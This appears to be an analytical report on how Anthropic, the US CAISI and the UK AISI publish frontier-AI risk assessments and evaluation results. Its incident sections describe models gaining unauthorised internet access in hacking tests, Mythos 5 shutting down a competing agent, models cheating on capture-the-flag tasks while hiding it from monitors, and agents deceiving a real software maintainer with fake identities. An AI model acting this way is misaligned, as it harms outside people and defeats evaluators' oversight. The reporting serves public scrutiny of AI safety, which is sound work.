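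The threshold for automated research changed too. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI was making research dramatically faster but other factors kept the overall rate of progress constant. The company says the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has been difficult to define, which is a reasonable defence. The August report has a section on the changes to the thresholds, but its finding of "not crossed" isn't quite equivalent to February's.

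Anthropic published unfavourable results, but the outside reviews suggest that its own conclusions were sometimes too reassuring. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found in May that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on how the two versions differed.

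In its August report, Anthropic again rated the danger from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had probably not doubled the speed. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This may not be the threshold that makes external review compulsory. But Anthropic itself judges when review is compulsory, so it matters that a reviewer with extensive private data could disagree with it about such a threshold.

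The terms of the reviews varied as well. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, though the policy's compulsory process would not have allowed a veto. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Under the better terms of the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions affected METR's findings.

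Neither review covered the section on chemical and biological weapons, which described the filter failure. The reviews came out 67 and 83 days after the report, so readers who wanted an independent opinion on automated research had to wait almost half the longest interval between reports.

Anthropic published another critique, which it had asked Mythos 5 to write with access to internal documents. According to iXBT, the critique described the report as mostly candid but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that the report omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model and not an independent reviewer, but its objections are specific enough that the Trust or METR could ask about them.

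### Whether system cards have stood in for Risk Reports

System cards have filled gaps between the Risk Reports but have not replaced them. Anthropic's policy allows this. When the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new risks, which can be in a system card. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

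Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model only with those in the latest Risk Report. In the current version, the comparison includes any model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, in a system card or elsewhere. Once a system card has covered a powerful model, a slightly better successor may need no separate analysis before the next Risk Report. This avoids repetition, but several small improvements in a row could add up to a large one without triggering a separate analysis, leaving it to be covered in the next scheduled Risk Report.

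Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 between its first two Risk Reports, so for several months readers had to rely on other documents for information about its most capable models. Those documents could not replace the Risk Report's review of the company's earlier safeguards.

### The July incidents and the higher rating

On 30 July 2026, after the second report's coverage date but before its publication, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside computer systems in three incidents. All three happened in hacking tests built by the same external partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

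Anthropic had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered a fourth that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this incident. After finding it, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else of similar or worse severity.

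The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, before Anthropic published its first Risk Report. That report covered the same model and rated the risk of sabotage as very low. Anthropic did not conceal the incident, because it did not know about it. Even when a report is published on schedule, it can be no better than the monitoring it relies on. In this case, the internal search missed the incident, which was found while evidence was being prepared for an outside reviewer.

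Anthropic used the July disclosures in this report, although the coverage date would have let it leave them for the next one. The company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and SC Media reports that it cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* also points to results from controlled tests, including one in which Mythos 5 shut down an agent competing for the same resources. Anthropic wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the new rating was a cautious choice.

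The two ratings concern the same danger, which the February report called "sabotage" and the August report called "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Under both names, the policy defines it as the risk of a model with wide access and some autonomy carrying out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. SC Media misleadingly described the category as covering smaller hazards.

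The models and the evidence both differ, however, so the change doesn't measure how much more dangerous any one model became. Comparisons between system cards need the same caution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 before the August report and Claude Opus 5.5 after it, in September. A higher rating in the later card could reflect the company's new view of its systems as a whole, even if Opus 5.5 is no riskier than Opus 5.

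Anthropic's explanations of the incidents changed more than its rating did. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But it had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

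### The share offering

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public gives it a commercial reason to be careful about what it publishes. A private funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, and by the autumn of 2026 it had filed its registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A higher risk rating or an account of failed bioweapon filters could worry investors. Withholding such information could also create legal risk, because a company that sells shares is liable for misleading statements about material risks.

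So far the offering has not stopped the reports. Anthropic published the August report while it was preparing to list, and METR published its doubts about the early-warning threshold in November. In September Anthropic released its third report since March 2025 on misuse of its models, including attempts at research that could have supported biological weapons. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* notes that the release came two days after one of the company's researchers resigned over safety. The misuse reports have no fixed schedule, so Anthropic could have held that one until after the offering without being late.

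The schedule for Risk Reports leaves Anthropic some of the same freedom. The window for the third report opened on 14 November 2026 and closes three months later, so Anthropic could publish after the sale and still keep its promise. Investors who relied on the latest Risk Report in the autumn were reading about the models in use in mid-July. The third report will be a better test, particularly if it contains bad news and the company has new shareholders to answer to.

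Anthropic has meanwhile started another series of reports on a fixed schedule. In the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, promises to publish such a report every year. The report assesses progress towards the company's charter and ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Only one has been published, so it is too early to tell whether the series will last.

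### Did version 3.0 give up firm commitments?

Anthropic gave up its most important commitment. Under version 2.2, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with plans Anthropic expects to carry out on its own and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in certain cases, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

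In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the policy a plan of action and concluded that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". He argued that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so everything rests on trust, but he counted the periodic Risk Reports among the parts that matter most. GovAI calls the reporting schedule a commitment. Both descriptions are partly right. The wording is firm and everyone could see a missed date, but no outsider can enforce the promise, and the board can amend it.

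Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, its models did well enough on quick tests that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and said that it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development.

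The argument about security is strong, because a promise that nobody can keep doesn't protect anyone. The argument about competitors is a weaker reason for this change, because Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the original commitment. One of Calvin's criticisms is that Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down or stop. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company in some way, including strict biological filtering, a delay to Mythos and its extensive reports and cards. Those decisions are evidence of good faith, but they don't commit the company to making similar ones in future.

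The February 2026 policy rewrite improved disclosure, because Anthropic previously had no public schedule for reports on all its models. It may also have made unfavourable findings easier to report. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have obliged the company to adopt safeguards it thought it could not build, which gave it a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Under the new policy, Anthropic could raise its misalignment rating in August without having to pause anything. This should make it more likely to keep publishing the reports when findings are bad, but it also makes the August rating weaker evidence of what Anthropic would publish if a finding did require a pause.

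## Why did US federal reporting stop?

Federal reporting on frontier models stopped twice. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order that had required developers to send safety results to the government, as his party had promised before the election. Then, in June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the government's own testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. They have not publicly explained that decision, and the centre still published two more assessments in July.

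### The duty to report to the government

President Biden created the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. It applied to companies developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model that could seriously endanger national security or public health and safety. Until the Commerce Department set a technical definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

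Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, who held the resulting model weights, and how they protected the runs and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what they had done about the dangers these tests revealed. Companies with very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' location and computing power.

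Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The Act allows the government to demand information from companies to study the country's industrial base, but it limits what officials can publish from confidential submissions. The reports would therefore have informed officials, not the public. Critics objected that a law about military supplies was a poor basis for a standing duty to report on software.

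Biden's order required information "on an ongoing basis" but set no interval. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports, in which a company above the threshold would have said whether it was training such a model or building such a cluster, or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

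This would have been a fully periodic report, and it would have covered unreleased models too. However, only the government would have known when a company missed a quarterly report.

The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so no quarterly report ever fell due. It does not appear to have issued a final rule since. Three days after the revocation, Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and undo whatever conflicted with his policy of removing obstacles to American AI. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, giving as their reason that the order held back innovation.

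Trump could end the reporting duty without Congress because a president had created it by executive order. He left the Defense Production Act unchanged, so a later president could revive the duty with another order for as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

### What the testing centre published

The Commerce Department's testing centre survived the change of president. Under Biden it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It and its British counterpart, AISI, published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Every full model assessment it is known to have published under the new name is about a Chinese model.

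The centre did have results on American models. In May 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models. The agreements let the centre test models before and after release, and in classified settings. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. The centre has published few of these results, so most of its work was already out of public view before anyone told it to stop publishing.

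The centre published its first assessment as CAISI in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

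That November, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It evaluated DeepSeek again in April 2026, and two more assessments followed in July.

| Date | Model | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
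| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| 23 July 2026, updated 12 August | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI (tested jointly with AISI) | Well below the leading models at hacking, but took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts |

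The centre chose Chinese models as a matter of policy. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates".

That political use is a reason to compare the results with other measurements. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* made that comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The centre found a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. The two used different tests, and some of the centre's were private, so the disagreement doesn't prove bias. But reports on a rival country's models reveal little about whether the government would publish bad news about American ones.

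None of these assessments had a due date. They came out between a few days and about five months after Chinese releases, so silence alone was not enough for outsiders to know that anything had changed. Outsiders learned of the halt from the press.

### From April to June 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall replaced him.

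On 5 May the Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the afternoon of 11 May the announcement was gone from the department's website, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House gave Reuters a reason. Deleting the page did not necessarily end the agreements, and copies of the text survive elsewhere.

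On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. According to a letter by the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026), Trump told the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models. These officials would also decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers.

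The Wall Street Journal reported the halt a week later, in a story that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they put the executive order into effect. The Journal also reported that White House officials had ordered the May deletion while they were finishing the executive order.

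Both claims came from unnamed people "familiar with the matter". A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together. By 10 June the Asian technology press was covering the news, and *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a growing argument in Washington over who should assess powerful models. No written instruction has become public, so its exact scope is unknown.

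### Two assessments after the halt

The halt was not complete. CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the centre was still working on the text more than a month after the reported instruction.

It is a full, 21-page assessment. The centre found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused when testers had it build working attacks step by step as an agent. Users can remove these safeguards because Z.ai has published the model's weights.

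The report also gives American models' scores on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The centre had tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The June instruction therefore cannot have been a blanket ban on publishing American models' cyberattack abilities, unless officials had already relaxed it.

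On 23 July the centre published again, this time with AISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack that AISI had given Mythos Preview in the spring. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

That one success was bad news for any government worried about cyberattacks, because Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 within days. The four publicly released models that had already completed the range were all closed, meaning their developers controlled access to them.

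The simplest explanation for the July reports is that the instruction did not apply to Chinese models, which the Action Plan tells the centre to write about. Officials may also have approved each report individually, or the instruction may have been temporary. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

However, the reports had become narrower. The 2025 DeepSeek report included the tests for Communist Party narratives, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on propaganda or censorship. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking, and the institutes attributed this narrow scope to how the model was hosted. Because of these omissions, the reporting fails the second check of persistence, which concerns coverage.

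The Kimi K3 assessment, which the institutes updated on 12 August, is the latest known. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which suggests that no later model assessment had appeared by then.

### Questions from Congress

The first known questions from Congress came on 30 June, when Senator Budd led a bipartisan group of senators in writing to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that publication helped American companies compete, because both model developers and benchmark designers learn from the centre's work. This was a shrewd argument to make to this administration because it did not depend on any view about the dangers of AI.

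The two letters known from August asked about related matters. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked how the government decides to restrict access to advanced models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). On 13 August, the Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick why the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The centre had not stopped publishing assessments altogether, and Khanna did not claim that it had.

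It is unclear whether any of the letters received a substantive answer. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint did not single out the centre. Khanna and Lofgren belong to the minority party, which normally cannot force an agency to produce documents.

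### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The June order also required a framework for testing advanced models. The White House finished the framework in August but had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). MeriTalk, which covers government technology, noted that the administration had not said what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it.

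Secrecy mattered more by then because the government was already restricting particular models. It had forced Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. In their August letter, the five senators called this a "black-box" process and warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable without notice. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

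The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. The government's first response came quickly, but officials had redacted almost all of its 132 pages (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The pages revealed little except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, argued that secret criteria invite corruption and make honest mistakes harder to catch.

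The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents. Withholding individual test results can protect security, but security is a weaker reason to withhold the rules of the testing process, because a government can explain who tests a model and who may delay its release without describing how to carry out an attack.

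On 29 September Trump announced a different arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

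An outside auditor could see much that the public can't, so the accord may lead to better checking within the companies. But it does not replace the centre's published assessments, in which anyone could read the government's own measurements. By November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

### What continued

The centre kept testing models, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources and two people who spoke to Transformer, all unnamed. Transformer also reported that the centre seemed to have tested one of the restricted Anthropic models days before it went offline, and that Fall had reportedly been briefed on its abilities. Those results apparently had little influence on the decision, and the public has not seen them.

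CAISI's findings have not come out through the companies either. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported its findings only in private. Either way, readers could not use the system cards to replace the missing government reports.

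The centre also kept working on methods. In the autumn, under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), it helped launch a chemistry test called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the centre developed the test with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, under a February 2025 agreement. The test has 600 questions on chemistry that could be put to good or harmful use, such as how to synthesise a compound.

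Scale ran the evaluation on about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. More worryingly, the models answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale published these results itself, but one of its executives said that analysing them and deciding what to do about them was the government's job.

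On 24 November the centre published NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" means how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Good guidance would make other people's evaluations more reliable, but it does not assess any particular model.

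The centre's independence had meanwhile become less certain. Its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026). Critics feared that the White House might soften or alter findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request.

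### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Security is the explanation with the best documentary support. The June order created a classified process for measuring hacking ability, and officials would have had an obvious reason to stop a civilian office from publishing similar measurements while they set up that process. The timing also fits. But secrecy about hacking scores cannot be the whole explanation, because the centre published such scores for American models in July. One of those models, Mythos Preview, came from the same family as a model the administration had barred foreigners from using.

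Rivalry between offices would explain some of what security concerns do not. Trump gave the new benchmarking work to the Treasury and the security agencies, and some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal that the centre was already doing it. The same story reported that a national security memo from that week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the centre. This shows that authority was moving away from the Commerce Department. But the claim that Cairncross and his allies wanted the halt in order to gain more say rests on unnamed officials, some of whom were annoyed with him.

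The two explanations are compatible. An official can sincerely believe that evaluation belongs with the security agencies and also want more control over it.

The administration's feud with Anthropic, Burns's former employer, is a plausible reason for his removal but a weak one for the halt. Some officials linked the feud to his dismissal, and Khanna wrote that many people believed this. But no public evidence connects it to the decision about publishing. Burns had been gone for more than a month when the instruction came, and Fall was running the centre. The announcement that disappeared in May concerned three of Anthropic's competitors.

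The lack of a director cannot explain the June instruction either, because Fall still held the post. He left later in the summer, and the head of NIST became acting director. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a rewrite of the Associated Press story, attributes the halt to the lack of a leader and wrongly places it in August. The vacancy may still help explain why no assessment is known to have followed Kimi K3, or why the propaganda tests disappeared. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP linked the tests' disappearance to the vacancy when they released Khanna's letter, but that link rests only on timing.

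Money is another possible constraint. Congress allocated the centre $10 million, according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026) who wanted full funding for NIST's work on AI. Transformer put the centre's budget for the year at about $15 million, including part of a government loan, and AISI's at almost six times as much. A small staff may have had to choose between testing models and writing reports, which would have slowed publication even without an instruction from the White House.

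There is no good evidence that AI companies as a group wanted the halt, and OpenAI argued for the opposite. In a policy blueprint published around the time of the June order, it called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could carry out sophisticated tests and had good relationships with leading developers. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, OpenAI also made the case to officials directly. OpenAI had its own interest in the outcome, since security agencies might be quicker than a familiar civilian office to delay a release. Still, its support for the centre makes it harder to blame the halt on industry pressure.

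Most likely, officials who wanted security agencies to control evaluation stopped a civilian office from publishing on its own, but still allowed reports on Chinese models that suited the administration. This is an inference from the order, the timing and the July reports, and a written copy of the instruction could prove it wrong.

Whatever their motive, the officials had no legal duty to publish. The centre's responsibilities are not set by statute, and its assessments had no schedule. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would write those responsibilities into law and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to close, but Congress would also have to require it to publish its reports to protect them.

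## Do the UK institute and international bodies publish on a schedule?

AISI, the UK institute, publishes often but has no obligation to publish on a schedule. In its first two years it tested dozens of models but publicly named very few of them. It began naming models regularly in 2026 and continued after its American counterpart had largely stopped. Of the main international efforts, only the International AI Safety Report has appeared regularly, and it reviews other people's research instead of testing models.

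### Two years of mostly private results

AISI opened in November 2023 and at first reported mainly on its own growth. It published its third numbered progress report in February 2024 and its fourth in May, covering topics such as hiring and partnerships, but no fifth followed.

The UK institute's detailed results on named models that year were the two joint reports with the US institute, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The tests covered biological research, software engineering and other skills. In January 2026 the business magazine Raconteur still counted only those two detailed evaluations. It missed a November 2025 post on the alignment of three Claude models, but even including that post, few detailed results were public.

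By December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had evaluated more than 30 models. It had shared the results mainly "within government channels and with AI companies", according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pooled those two years of tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025. The success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks, for example, rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. AISI left model and company names out of its own results because it wanted to illustrate trends rather than rank developers.

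In its work on safeguards, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. Because the scores are unlabelled, a customer choosing between the two cannot tell which is which, and readers cannot tell whether a company's newer model did worse than its last one.

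AISI wrote that it aimed to publish "regular editions" of the report. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry AISI belongs to, sounded more definite when it described the report as "now becoming a regular publication" in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Neither said how often it would appear, and the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives no date for the next edition.

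As of 25 November 2026, AISI's list of posts did not include a second edition. The report was late if "regular" means twice a year, but not if it means yearly. OpenAI's promise to update its hub "periodically" is vague in the same way. Such vagueness is odd in a government publication, since ministries routinely set dates for recurring statistics.

AISI has updated some of the report's findings separately. In July 2026 it published a new estimate of how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the frontier in hacking. It also disclosed for the first time that its internal tests in 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months. The December report had included only an estimate for general ability, four to eight months, which AISI calculated from outside data.

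### A year of named models

From April 2026 AISI published something new about named models at least every two months.

| Date (2026) | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 68.6% on the hardest tasks; first to complete "The Last Ones" |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 71.4% on the hardest tasks; second to complete "The Last Ones" |
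| May | Newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview | Simulated networks | Completed both networks |
| July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | Four to seven months behind closed models |
| 21 July | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | Cheating during hacking tasks | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
| 23 July | Kimi K3 (with the US centre) | Hacking | Behind leading closed American models |
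| By 5 August | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking challenge with internet access | 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs |
| 28 September | GPT-6 Astra | Simulations in which a model could attack a software supply chain | Unsanctioned attacks more frequent than with earlier OpenAI models |
| 23 October | Claude Mythos 5 | Study of the summer incident | Analysis of why it attempted a supply-chain attack |
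| 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | "Zero Energy", a simulated network | 12 of 12 runs; 11 of 11 completed runs; none |

The publication dates follow releases and incidents, not a calendar, but repeated testing has still been useful. Digital Today reported close scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the hardest tasks, and according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI concluded that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* concludes from the July comparison that defenders have less time to prepare before an ability becomes available to anyone.

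The July study of cheating affects how much the other scores can be trusted. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises with clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI's definition of cheating covered shortcuts, workarounds and actions that the rules prohibited, such as searching online for the answer or attacking the machine that hosted the test. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

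GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If each model had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. All the rates are lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed cases. Questioning the models afterwards did not help much, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning did not help much either, since GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of unauthorised actions in 40% of cases. Undetected cheating would make hacking scores too high, because a model that finds the answer online gets credit for a skill it has not shown.

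A week after the study, AISI found a much worse case. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that, in ten runs of a nearly impossible hacking challenge, agents had taken action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. One agent used fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. AISI did not believe any real harm had resulted.

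AISI published its account within eight days of noticing the transfers, although the incident reflected badly on it. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block malicious activity. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, and it could not monitor runs in real time. In October it published an update on its security changes, including the work still to do, and then a study of Mythos 5's behaviour. This is the best evidence in AISI's record on the fourth check, which concerns unfavourable results, because a high hacking score embarrasses someone other than AISI.

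Zero Energy, the December test, simulates the network of a company with valuable research. AISI spent five months building it and did not plant a way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took the five hours cited in the headline, and the median was about 15 hours.

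AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted by The Jakarta Post. AISI also disclosed that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers had intended, though no passwords (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The result is therefore a floor for an attacker who is already inside such a network, and weaker evidence about one who has to break in. As in AISI's earlier simulations, there were no human defenders.

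AISI will correct the starting position in the next version and also plans to test a start from outside the network. It will have to rerun the Astra models to compare the new scores with December's.

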